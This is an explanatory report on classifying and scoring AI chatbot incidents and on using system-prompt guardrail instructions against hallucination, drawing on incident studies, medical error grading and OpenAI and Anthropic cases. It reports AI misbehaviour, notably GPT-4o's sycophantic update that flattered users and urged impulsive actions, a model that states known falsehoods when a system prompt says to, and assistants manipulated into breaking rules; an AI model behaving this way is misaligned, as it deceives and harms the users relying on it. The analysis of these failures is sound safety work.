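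NIST, the US standards agency, sorts incidents first by whether somebody attacked the system. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) classifies hallucinations as malfunctions and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the model's input, as a cybersecurity incident. If the assistant offers a customer a tree for £1, the classification depends on whether the model made up the price or the customer tricked it into agreeing.

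### Incidents collected from public reports

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its list of AI risks on failures that had already happened, while most such lists start from laws, company policies or theory. The researchers, who work at the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources. They kept the 68 that were text conversations, could harm the operator (which they call the "deployer"), and had credible evidence and a public record of all or much of the conversation.

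They then gave each conversation one or more of ten hazard labels:

| Hazard | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and fabrication | States false or misleading things that a user might believe |
| Interaction disconnect | Loses track of the conversation or gives an irrelevant answer |
| Operational disruption | Breaks its rules, typically because a user manipulated it |
| Brand-damaging conduct | Embarrasses or criticises the company it represents |
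| Unsettling interaction | Becomes aggressive, erratic or too personal |
| Vulnerable individual misguidance | Misses signs of danger or encourages self-harm |
| Criminal conduct | Encourages or helps with illegal acts |
| Violence and toxicity | Promotes violence or abuses people |
| Bias and discrimination | Shows prejudice against a group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information |

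Misinformation was the most common hazard, making up more than a third of the incidents. Interaction disconnect and operational disruption each made up about a tenth. No label covers wrong-language answers. The closest is interaction disconnect, which Le Jeune and colleagues found usually had little impact on the company.

In 87 percent of incidents, the main harm to the deployer was damage to its reputation, and in just over 10 percent it was legal liability. Financial loss was the main harm in only two incidents. In one of these, Google's Bard chatbot made a factual error in a promotional video, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by 100 billion dollars. The researchers attributed 76 percent of incidents to flaws in the model, 15 percent to deliberate abuse and 9 percent to technical faults. The deployer changed nothing in 69 percent of cases and shut the assistant down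 in 12 percent.

The figure for reputational harm depends heavily on the method. Incidents reach a public database because somebody publicised them, which itself does some damage to the company's reputation. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also recorded only harm to the deployer, and only the most serious harm in each incident. A customer who lost £40 to an invented refund policy and told nobody would not appear. The finding about misinformation is less circular, though false statements may be overrepresented because they are easy to show in a screenshot. The sample of 68 conversations is also too small for precise percentages.

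### Filters tried on the same incidents

Many operators run a filter, a separate program that checks messages for harmful content. To find out how many incidents a filter would have caught, Le Jeune and colleagues wrote a corrected version of each conversation by hand-editing a draft from GPT-4o. They ran ten filters on both versions. For comparison, they gave three general-purpose models the whole conversation and descriptions of the ten hazards. The table shows some of the results.

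| System | Bad conversations flagged, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLMGuard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

(The paper's own "false positive rate" is the share of a system's alarms that were false. For LLMGuard this is 40 percent, but the system flagged 51 percent of the corrected conversations.)

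Many of these filters look for abuse, threats or attacks, and an invented refund policy contains none of these. A filter also can't detect that the policy is false unless it has the real one. The general-purpose models did much better, but the incidents were public and some were famous, so the models' training data may have included them. The models wouldn't have that advantage with a small shop's returns policy.

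False alarms also matter more in a real product, where bad conversations are rare. Suppose 10 of a shop's 10,000 conversations are bad. At GPT-4o's rates, it would flag nine of them and about 735 of the others, so staff would read about 80 harmless conversations for each real failure. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because the corrected conversations still contain provocative user messages that an ordinary customer wouldn't send. Newer models have replaced all three in the table and may do better.

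### Severity, frequency and ease of detection

Severity is how bad a failure's consequences are. Frequency is how often the failure occurs, and ease of detection is how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. A hallucination rate measures only frequency. If one assistant misstates opening hours in 2 percent of its answers and another gives unsafe advice about weedkiller in 1 percent, the second is more dangerous despite its lower rate.

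Researchers measure severity much less often, even in medicine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies by Bednarczyk and colleagues. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, but only one study analysed the risk to patients. Some newer work reports hallucination rates and severity separately. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, gives its systems' hallucination rates and also scores the harmfulness of their answers on a three-point scale.

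A failure can be severe enough to rule out using a model for a task, even when the failure is rare and someone checks for it. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a project in Taiwanese hospitals where a model occasionally invented a vital sign, such as an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The team told the model not to introduce new values, and nurses had to review and confirm every note. The team still judged the risk unacceptable, so it had the software display the recorded vital signs directly and used the model only to summarise written reports.

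### Multiplying the three scores

Engineers have long combined severity, frequency and detection in failure mode and effects analysis, a method that the US military introduced in the 1940s and car makers later adopted. A team lists the ways a product can fail and gives each one three scores from 1 to 10, for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$). A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

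$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

If the garden centre's assistant invents a refund policy, a reasonable severity score is 7, because the customer may lose the price of a tree or the shop may have to honour the invented policy. Occurrence gets 4, because this happens only occasionally with retrieval in place. Detection gets 8, because the answer sounds like a real policy and no employee sees it before the customer does. A stray foreign word is a little more common but does little harm, and a few lines of code can often catch it.

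| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented refund policy | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Stray foreign word | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |

The shop should deal with the refund policy first, and the separate scores can help it decide how. If the software shows the shop's real policy beside every answer about refunds, customers can spot any discrepancy, and the detection score might fall from 8 to 4. That would halve the product to 112, even though the model would still invent policies as often as before.

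The products can also be misleading. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 2 comes to 36, while one with scores of 3, 4 and 4 comes to 48. The method ranks the second higher, even though the first might put somebody in hospital and the second might waste an afternoon. The scores are ranks, so a 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad.

Replacing the ranks with made-up quantities shows how far off the product can be:

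| Scores | Cost of one failure | How often | Share that nobody catches | Expected cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 2 | £50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 50p |
| 3, 4, 4 | £20 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.6p |

With these numbers, the failure that the method ranks lower costs about 80 times as much.

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that replaces the multiplication with a lookup table. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and assigns each failure a high, medium or low priority for action. The invented refund policy gets a high priority and the stray word a low one. The two failures with products of 36 and 48 both get a low priority, so the milder one no longer ranks above the worse one, but the worse one still doesn't come first. For that reason, it makes sense to review every failure with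 a severity of 9 or 10 separately, whatever its other scores.

### How doctors graded errors in medical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, applied a severity scheme to clinical notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences.

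Fifty doctors took part, and two of them checked each note against its transcript. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and marked relevant facts missing from the note as omissions. They rated an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements between the two doctors.

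| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Omissions were more common, but hallucinations were much more likely to be major. Fabrications made up 43 percent of the hallucinations, and negations, which stated the opposite of something in the consultation, made up 30 percent. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or invented a cause for a condition. Asgari and colleagues found the negations most worrying, because a reader without the transcript may not be able to tell which version is true.

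Although the rate was only 1.47 percent of sentences, the 450 notes contained 84 major hallucinations, or nearly one for every five notes. That average doesn't describe any single assistant. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, while one of the best produced only one in 25 notes. The article's list of the 18 experiments also includes one in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves.

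Asgari and colleagues then estimated the worst likely effect of the major errors, using levels adapted from the assessment of medical devices. The level rises if an error could affect more than one patient.

| Worst effect | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with recovery expected, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
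| Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with early recovery, upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

("Major" has a different meaning here. An error that could change a patient's treatment is major in the first grading, but its worst effect may still be only "considerable".)

They combined this level with the likelihood of the error in a grid, much like the car makers' table. The likelihood bands run from "very low", for errors in under 1 percent of notes, to "very high", for errors in over 90 percent. An experiment with 25 notes is too small to place an error reliably in the lowest band. A single error is already 4 percent, so only a result of no errors can count as very low. But a prompt that causes an error in 11 percent of notes would still produce no errors in 25 notes about one time in twenty.

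The grades are more trustworthy if doctors agree on them. Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments are subjective, which is why they used two reviewers and a senior clinician, but they don't report how often the two reviewers agreed. Two of the authors also reviewed all the annotations and scored their effect on safety. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts they tested. The grades may still be right, but an independent team might draw the line between major and minor differently.

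The rule would suit other assistants because it rates an error by whether it could affect a decision. A shop could call an error major if it might change what a customer buys, pays or does with a product. An invented refund policy would then be major, and a wrong founding date for the shop would be minor.

### Official and company scales

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, classifies events first by whether harm happened. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, property, rights, communities or the environment, or disrupts critical infrastructure. Financial loss counts as harm to property. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm of another kind, and a disaster disrupts a whole community or society. If harm could plausibly have followed but did not, the event is a hazard, or a serious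 hazard if the harm would have been serious. The OECD sets no thresholds for financial loss or number of injuries and leaves each country to decide what is serious.

The OECD has asked the international standards body ISO to turn the OECD's reporting form into a standard. The working draft, as presented in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (Garris, May 2026), defines an incident as any event that "results or can result in harm". The OECD classifies a near miss as a hazard, while the draft classifies it as an incident, so two countries using different definitions could report very different numbers of incidents for the same events.

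NIST has no comparable scale for hallucinations. Raunak and Cihon's categories separate attacks from malfunctions but don't rank either by severity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, describes updated incident response guidelines as still future work.

*A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a workshop talk by Thompson, who is from outside the agency, showed a scale that a group at MIT had used when asking experts to judge future risks from AI. The scale has thresholds for deaths and dollars.

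| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The thresholds make ratings easier to compare, but they suit governments better than shops. Under them, nearly any mistake by a garden centre's assistant would count as negligible, even one that cost as much as Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's false fare rule.

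The AI Incident Database rates severity on five levels, none of which is defined by a dollar amount. "Negligible" means a minor expense or inconvenience that is easy to fix, and "severe" includes cases in which a few people were, or almost were, killed or gravely injured. At most levels, near misses count the same as actual harm.

Giskard's scale, which Le Jeune and colleagues used for RealHarm, rates severity by the consequences for the company operating the assistant. An incident is high severity if it leads to negative coverage in major international media, a large fall in the share price or an urgent change to the assistant. It is medium if the effect is contained, such as local press coverage or a few refunds. Low-severity incidents include user complaints that the company did not respond to, so a company could keep an incident's rating low by ignoring the customer. The scale can help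 a company judge its own risk, but it is a poor measure of harm to users.

### Three hard cases

Three cases show where the scales give different ratings. In the first, a parent tells the garden centre's assistant in Polish that a child has eaten foxglove, a poisonous plant. The assistant correctly advises calling an ambulance, but in English, which the parent can't read. A neighbour translates just in time, and the child recovers without lasting injury. In the second, an assistant recommends a useless rose feed to a million people, and each spends two dollars on it. In the third, the garden centre's assistant tells a regular customer that the shop opens at midnight, and the customer laughs and ignores it.

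| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | MIT thresholds | Giskard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answer in an emergency | Serious hazard | Severe | Negligible | Low |
| Useless product, a million times | Incident, perhaps serious | Negligible for each customer | Substantial in total | Low, unless it leads to refunds or press coverage |
| Opening at midnight | Hazard at most | Negligible | Negligible | Low, or high if it makes international news |

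The emergency is rated anywhere from the lowest severity level to the second highest, depending on whether the scale measures the harm that happened or the harm that nearly happened. The near miss is more informative for an operator deciding what to fix, because the next parent may have no neighbour at home to help.

The severity of a symptom also depends on the situation. An English answer to a Polish question might deserve a 3 if the question is about compost, but it deserves a 10 in this emergency. With an occurrence score of 2 and a detection score of 3, the emergency's product is still only 60, well below the 224 for an invented refund policy. The car makers' table also gives the emergency a low priority. An operator can keep such a case from being overlooked by listing it separately and adding a safeguard specifically for it, such as a fixed emergency message in several languages.

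The second case depends on whether the scale adds up small harms. Perset and Aranda allow for this by defining an incident as an event "or series of events" and noting that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate reports on 13 types of harm, rates each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up across many incidents. Asgari and colleagues raise the level by one step when several patients could be affected, whether that means two or a million. A clearer approach is to record the severity for one person and the number of people affected separately, then combine them. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, names severity and spread as two such factors.

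If the invention were harmless, such as a false story about how a rose got its name, even a million repetitions would not make it an incident under the OECD's definition, because together they would still cause no harm. The operator would still have a reason to fix it, because a model that invents stories about roses may also invent advice about weedkiller, and it is safer to learn from the harmless errors.

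In the third case, the customer caught the error, so the detection score and the product are both low. But detection depends on who reads the answer. A regular, and probably a newcomer, would notice if the assistant said a garden centre opened at midnight, but only the regular would notice if it said nine instead of ten. Asgari and colleagues grade each error as if nobody will correct it, so severity doesn't depend on the reader's skill. The operator can then estimate detection across everyone likely to get the same answer, because even if nine customers in ten would notice a wrong opening time, the tenth still makes a wasted trip.

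## What guardrail instructions are and why they are used first

When the garden centre's assistant invents a refund policy, the operator will want to fix this the same day. The usual first step is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as "If the shop's pages don't answer a question about refunds, say so and give the shop's phone number."

That sentence is a guardrail instruction, a line in the system prompt meant to prevent or limit a particular failure. Many other lines have different purposes, such as setting a role ("You are the support agent for our garden centre") or supplying a fact ("We open at ten on Sundays"). One way to recognise a guardrail instruction is to ask which failure might return if someone deleted the line. The name can be confusing because people in the industry also call filter programs such as LlamaGuard "guardrails".

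### How other fixes differ

The other common fixes act on different parts of the assistant. The times in this table are rough estimates for a small operator, except the retraining time, which is for the developer.

| Fix | What it changes | Time to deploy | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail instruction | The directions in the model's input | Minutes to hours | Nothing |
| Retrieval | The facts in the model's input | Weeks to build, minutes to correct a page | Nothing about how the model uses the facts |
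| Output filter | Which finished answers reach the user | Hours to weeks | That no answer fails a check that code can make exactly |
| Decoding constraint | Which tokens the software may draw | Days to weeks, with access to the model's scores | That blocked tokens never appear |
| Retraining | The model's weights | Weeks to months | Nothing |

A filter can stop every answer containing Thai characters from reaching customers, but it can't ensure that a refund policy stated in an answer is true. Decoding constraints have the same limit. If the software allows only "yes", "no" or "ask our staff", the customer will get one of the three, but it may be wrong.

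Operators often combine these fixes. Anthropic runs a filter on questions to its Fable models and sends those on some sensitive topics to Claude Opus 5. The system prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes this routing so that the model can help users who chose Fable and are confused when Opus 5 answers. The filter sometimes catches harmless questions, though on average it acts in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

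### How a sentence changes an answer

An instruction, like everything else in the input, can affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Post-training makes the model act on the instruction. If reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the system prompt, the model learns to make such answers more probable.

Researchers can measure this shift directly. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model a new meaning for a word and records how the probabilities of the next word change. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, the size of the change varied widely between word pairs.

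A simplified calculation shows what such a shift can do. Let $p$ be the probability that the model abstains without an instruction, and $p'$ the probability with it. If the instruction adds $b$ to the score for abstaining, it multiplies the odds by $e^b$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $b = 3$, the odds of abstaining rise about twentyfold. The starting probabilities below are invented.

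| Question | Abstains without the instruction | Abstains with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday hours, which are on the shop's page | 0.1% | 2% |
| Refund for a dead tree, which no page covers | 5% | 51% |
| Name of the owner's dog, which no page mentions | 40% | 93% |

The instruction nearly solves the problem with the dog, but the model still makes up a refund policy about half the time. It also fails to give the Sunday hours to two in a hundred customers who should have received them. A well-trained model should do better because it can raise the score more when the answer is missing, although no finite increase can reduce the probability of guessing to zero.

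An instruction's influence can also fade as the text grows. Models use a mechanism called attention to weigh each earlier token when they compute the next one, and the instruction competes with everything written after it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested small Qwen models with the system prompt "answer only in French". Only 31 percent of the smallest model's long answers stayed in French throughout. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction raised the share to 94 percent, so the model could follow the instruction but had been giving it too little weight. In a larger model, too much weight raised the share of answers that drifted into talking about the instruction itself from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent.

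An operator can't adjust attention in a rented model, but can repeat an instruction near the end of the input. Anthropic can append a reminder of this kind to a user's message. According to the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, the reminder helps the model keep track of its instructions over long conversations.

Some lapses have causes other than weak attention. A habit from training may be stronger than the instruction, as when the small Qwen model trained to reason kept inventing tools. Or the model may be unable to judge whether the instruction applies, because "if you are unsure" has little effect on an error that looks like knowledge inside the model. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested models in five business roles and found clear patterns in the instructions they broke, but could not isolate a single mechanism.

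Obeying the system prompt also carries risks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It complies more often than they do when a system prompt tells it to state something it knows is untrue.

### Anthropic's line against guessing

Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, contains two sentences, absent from its Fable 5 prompt, about unverified details. If Claude can't verify a web address, ID, figure, name or fact, it should say so when it gives the detail. If it has "no real basis" for one, it should say that it doesn't know "rather than guessing".

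Besides requiring accuracy, these sentences distinguish a doubtful memory, which the user may still find useful, from a pure guess, and give instructions for each. Most of the details they list are arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from patterns. The same part of the prompt also requires support for a person's name, so Claude shouldn't call a user Rose just because her email address begins with "rose".

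An instruction of this kind relies on Claude to judge whether it has a real basis for an answer, so it may not help when a familiar name makes the model more likely to answer. This happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with somebody else's paper: recognizing his name had already suppressed its tendency to decline.

Anthropic varies the wording by model. The Opus 5 prompt dated 9 November 2026, the day Fable 5.2 came out, lacks both sentences. It has only a milder rule, also in the Fable prompts, that Claude should say when it isn't certain of something it recalls and suggest a web search. The stricter wording may address a particular weakness in Fable 5.1. That would fit the argument in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) that prompts need continual adjustment to suit each model's quirks.

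A garden centre that builds a chat assistant on Claude gets none of these lines automatically. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the published prompts apply to the company's own website and apps, not to the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. For those companies, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends giving Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know". The guide says this can "drastically reduce false information" but gives no measurements. Its sample prompt supplies the exact sentence to use when a report lacks the necessary information, so the model doesn't have to invent a way to decline.

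The published prompts are also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published text doesn't mention. The model replied that the rules for it came from separate blocks, which the software adds for each enabled feature. Those blocks may contain further guardrail instructions.

### Supplying a fact or a stricter condition

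The Opus 5 prompt fills one gap in the model's knowledge, which is reliable only up to May 2026. On 12 June, to comply with US export controls, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. It restored access on 1 July. Without this information in the prompt, Opus 5 might produce an answer denying that these events happened.

The prompt gives the dates, notes that Claude knows about the events only from this notice, and tells it to confirm them. It also tells Claude to check for newer information when it can search. Willison describes the notice as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers on the subject.

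Most of this notice works like retrieval, because it puts the right answer in the input. An instruction not to guess could at best have produced "I don't know". The garden centre could likewise paste its real refund policy into the system prompt. This becomes impractical for hundreds of policies, since every conversation would include all of them and somebody would have to keep them current.

The rule on children's medicine in the Opus 5 prompt depends instead on whether Claude can find the product's label. If a user asks for a dose and Claude can't find the label, it gives no number from memory, however sure it is, and refers the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. It is much easier to establish whether Claude has found the label than whether it has a "real basis" for a number, and an operator can check this afterwards in the log. Claude will sometimes withhold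 a dose it remembers correctly, but that is reasonable when a small error could hurt an infant.

### An instruction against flattery

Developers also use instructions in emergencies, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one. On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI realised something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

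The cause was in the update's training, which combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

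Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after the change. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the old system message and called the new one an antidote. OpenAI later said the old line had not caused the problem and the new one was a temporary workaround.

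So the new line had to counteract a tendency that remained in the weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that prompting alone can't easily undo flattery learned in training. OpenAI says the prompt change was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but gives no figure for how far it succeeded. The rollback started soon afterwards, which left little time to measure the effect.

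### An instruction against goblins

A year later, OpenAI used an instruction against a less serious habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this habit through several models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming, since a single "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless.

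The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and an investigation found that the creatures appeared mostly in responses from the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT then offered. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI then reused some of the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples, which reinforced the habit. The fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigators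 also found an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company added an instruction to the prompt.

Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to talk about the six creatures, "or other animals or creatures", unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

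Because the ban covers animals in general, it includes frogs, even though OpenAI had found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A programmer working on a game about frogs has to rely on the exception for relevant creatures. The instruction also did not change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who want "to let the creatures run free".

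### Four premises for trying an instruction first

OpenAI's two cases suggest a general argument for trying a guardrail instruction before other fixes. It rests on four premises:

1. An instruction is quick, cheap and reversible.
2. It reduces the failure.
3. Its side effects are small, or the operator can detect them.
4. It does not displace the lasting repair.

If all four are true, the operator loses little by starting with an instruction, even one that helps only slightly.

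Guardrail instructions are quick to add, cheap to run and easy to reverse. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt in one night, while restoring the old model took another day. Anthropic can update a prompt just as fast. Its Opus 5 prompt of 30 October lists Fable 5.1 as the newest Fable model, and the version of 9 November lists Fable 5.2, which was released that day. Opus 5 could not have learned that name in training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so adding a 40-token line to 100,000 requests costs $32. Deleting the line restores the old prompt exactly.

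Writing a guardrail instruction is the smallest part of the work, because the operator also has to test it, and test it again whenever the model changes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "instructions written for earlier models" among its topics, which suggests that old instructions can cause problems of their own. Deleting a bad instruction also doesn't undo what customers have already done based on the assistant's answers.

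One sentence can change a model's behaviour a great deal. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its abstention rate fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent, so a different sentence might make a model abstain more. But a model may be easier to push towards guessing than away from it. Parakhin's objection that a trained habit may outweigh an instruction also applies here, and the tool-inventing Qwen model improved only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Whether an instruction reduces a failure has to be measured separately for each failure and model.

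**Small or detectable side effects.** An instruction leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an operator can run the same saved questions with and without it and compare the answers. Retraining makes this comparison harder because it can change many behaviours at once. But operators tend to test for the failure they have just tried to fix, so they may miss side effects elsewhere. For example, a customer who receives a needless "I don't know" may leave without complaining, and the answer will look properly cautious in the log.

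Willison found a harmless example in the Fable 5.1 prompt, which includes a sample reply to a parent who wants a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog. The reply declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, Claude offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. Someone who hadn't read the prompt would have had no reason to suspect the idea came from it.

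Large collections of rules may also hold back newer models. Anthropic cut the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, by 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar said the new models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. This is a developer's impression of a coding tool, so it is weak evidence about adding one line to the prompt of a shop's assistant, but it does count against adding a new line after every complaint.

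An instruction can protect users while engineers work on a slower, lasting fix. OpenAI also fixed the cause in both of its emergencies. It began restoring the old GPT-4o the day after changing the prompt, and it had already removed the goblin reward when it wrote the instruction for Codex. For some gaps in a model's knowledge, such as events after its training, putting the right text in the input may be enough for the existing model.

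But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to keep investigating. It controls the model's weights, employs people to investigate, and faced complaints from a great many users. A garden centre has none of these advantages, and may not look any further once the complaints stop. If its assistant invented a refund policy because a search kept returning the page on unopened goods, an instruction to admit ignorance could hide the fault while the search kept failing for other questions. The shop can reduce this risk by recording the failure as unresolved until someone finds the cause.

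## Whether guardrail instructions reduce hallucination

Researchers can measure an instruction's effect by running the same model with and without it and counting how many hallucinations and how many correct answers disappear. Most of the tests below report only the drop in hallucinations. Across the tests, that drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly 90%.

### A legal chatbot in five versions

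*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that helps people in India with consumer complaints, such as a dispute with an airline or a bank. The chatbot runs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and retrieves four passages of legal text for each message.

The plain version's system prompt describes the bot's role and the order in which it should ask questions. The researchers studied this version's hallucinations and made a second version with three added instructions against them. The bot should give an organisation's address, phone number or similar details "only if it is present in the context". If the details are missing, it should say so and suggest how the user could find them. In a draft legal letter, it should write a placeholder such as "[Address]".

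These instructions are carefully written, because they specify both the failure to avoid and what the model should do instead. They also address mistakes the bot actually made. For example, when asked about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the plain version gave two phone numbers that were not in the retrieved text.

The other three versions add checks or divide the work. To compare all five, the researchers had another language model play the customer, using summaries of 30 earlier chats. A detector built on a language model then counted the serious hallucinations.

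| Version | Per turn, all chats pooled | Per turn, averaged by chat | Chats affected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.82 | 0.79 | 18 |
| With the three instructions | 0.77 | 0.89 | 19 |
| Instructions and an editing step | 0.45 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Instructions and a fact-checking step | 0.59 | 0.59 | 15 |
| Separate roles | 0.42 | 0.43 | 14 |

Anaokar and colleagues conclude that every method beat the plain version, but the instructions alone did slightly worse than the plain version on two of these three measures. The first two columns can disagree because a short chat full of errors raises the per-chat average more than the pooled figure. With only 30 chats per version, a difference of one affected chat could easily be due to chance. The detector adds more noise, since only about 55 percent of the hallucinations it flagged were real in an earlier check. The safest reading is that the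 instructions had no clear effect.

The editing step is also an instruction, but the model receives it with a finished answer and the retrieved text, and has to remove whatever the retrieved text doesn't support. Comparing two texts is probably easier than writing an answer without making anything up. But the test may overstate how well the editing step works, because the editor's prompt and the detector's prompt define a hallucination in almost identical words, so the editor was removing the same things the detector checked for.

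The version with the fewest hallucinations per turn has none of the three instructions. It splits the job into four roles: a receptionist that passes each message on, a paralegal that asks questions, a lawyer that advises, and a drafter that writes documents. Because the paralegal only asks questions, it makes few factual claims that could be wrong.

The researchers did not count correct answers that the bot withheld because of the instructions, so the table would not show any cases where it withheld a correct phone number, for example.

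### False details planted in medical cases

A larger experiment found a much clearer benefit. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They gave every case to six models under three experimental conditions and collected 5,400 answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

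With ordinary settings, the six models accepted the false detail in 66 percent of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the rate to 44 percent. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53 to 23 percent. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, as one would expect if the models' most likely answer already accepted the false detail.

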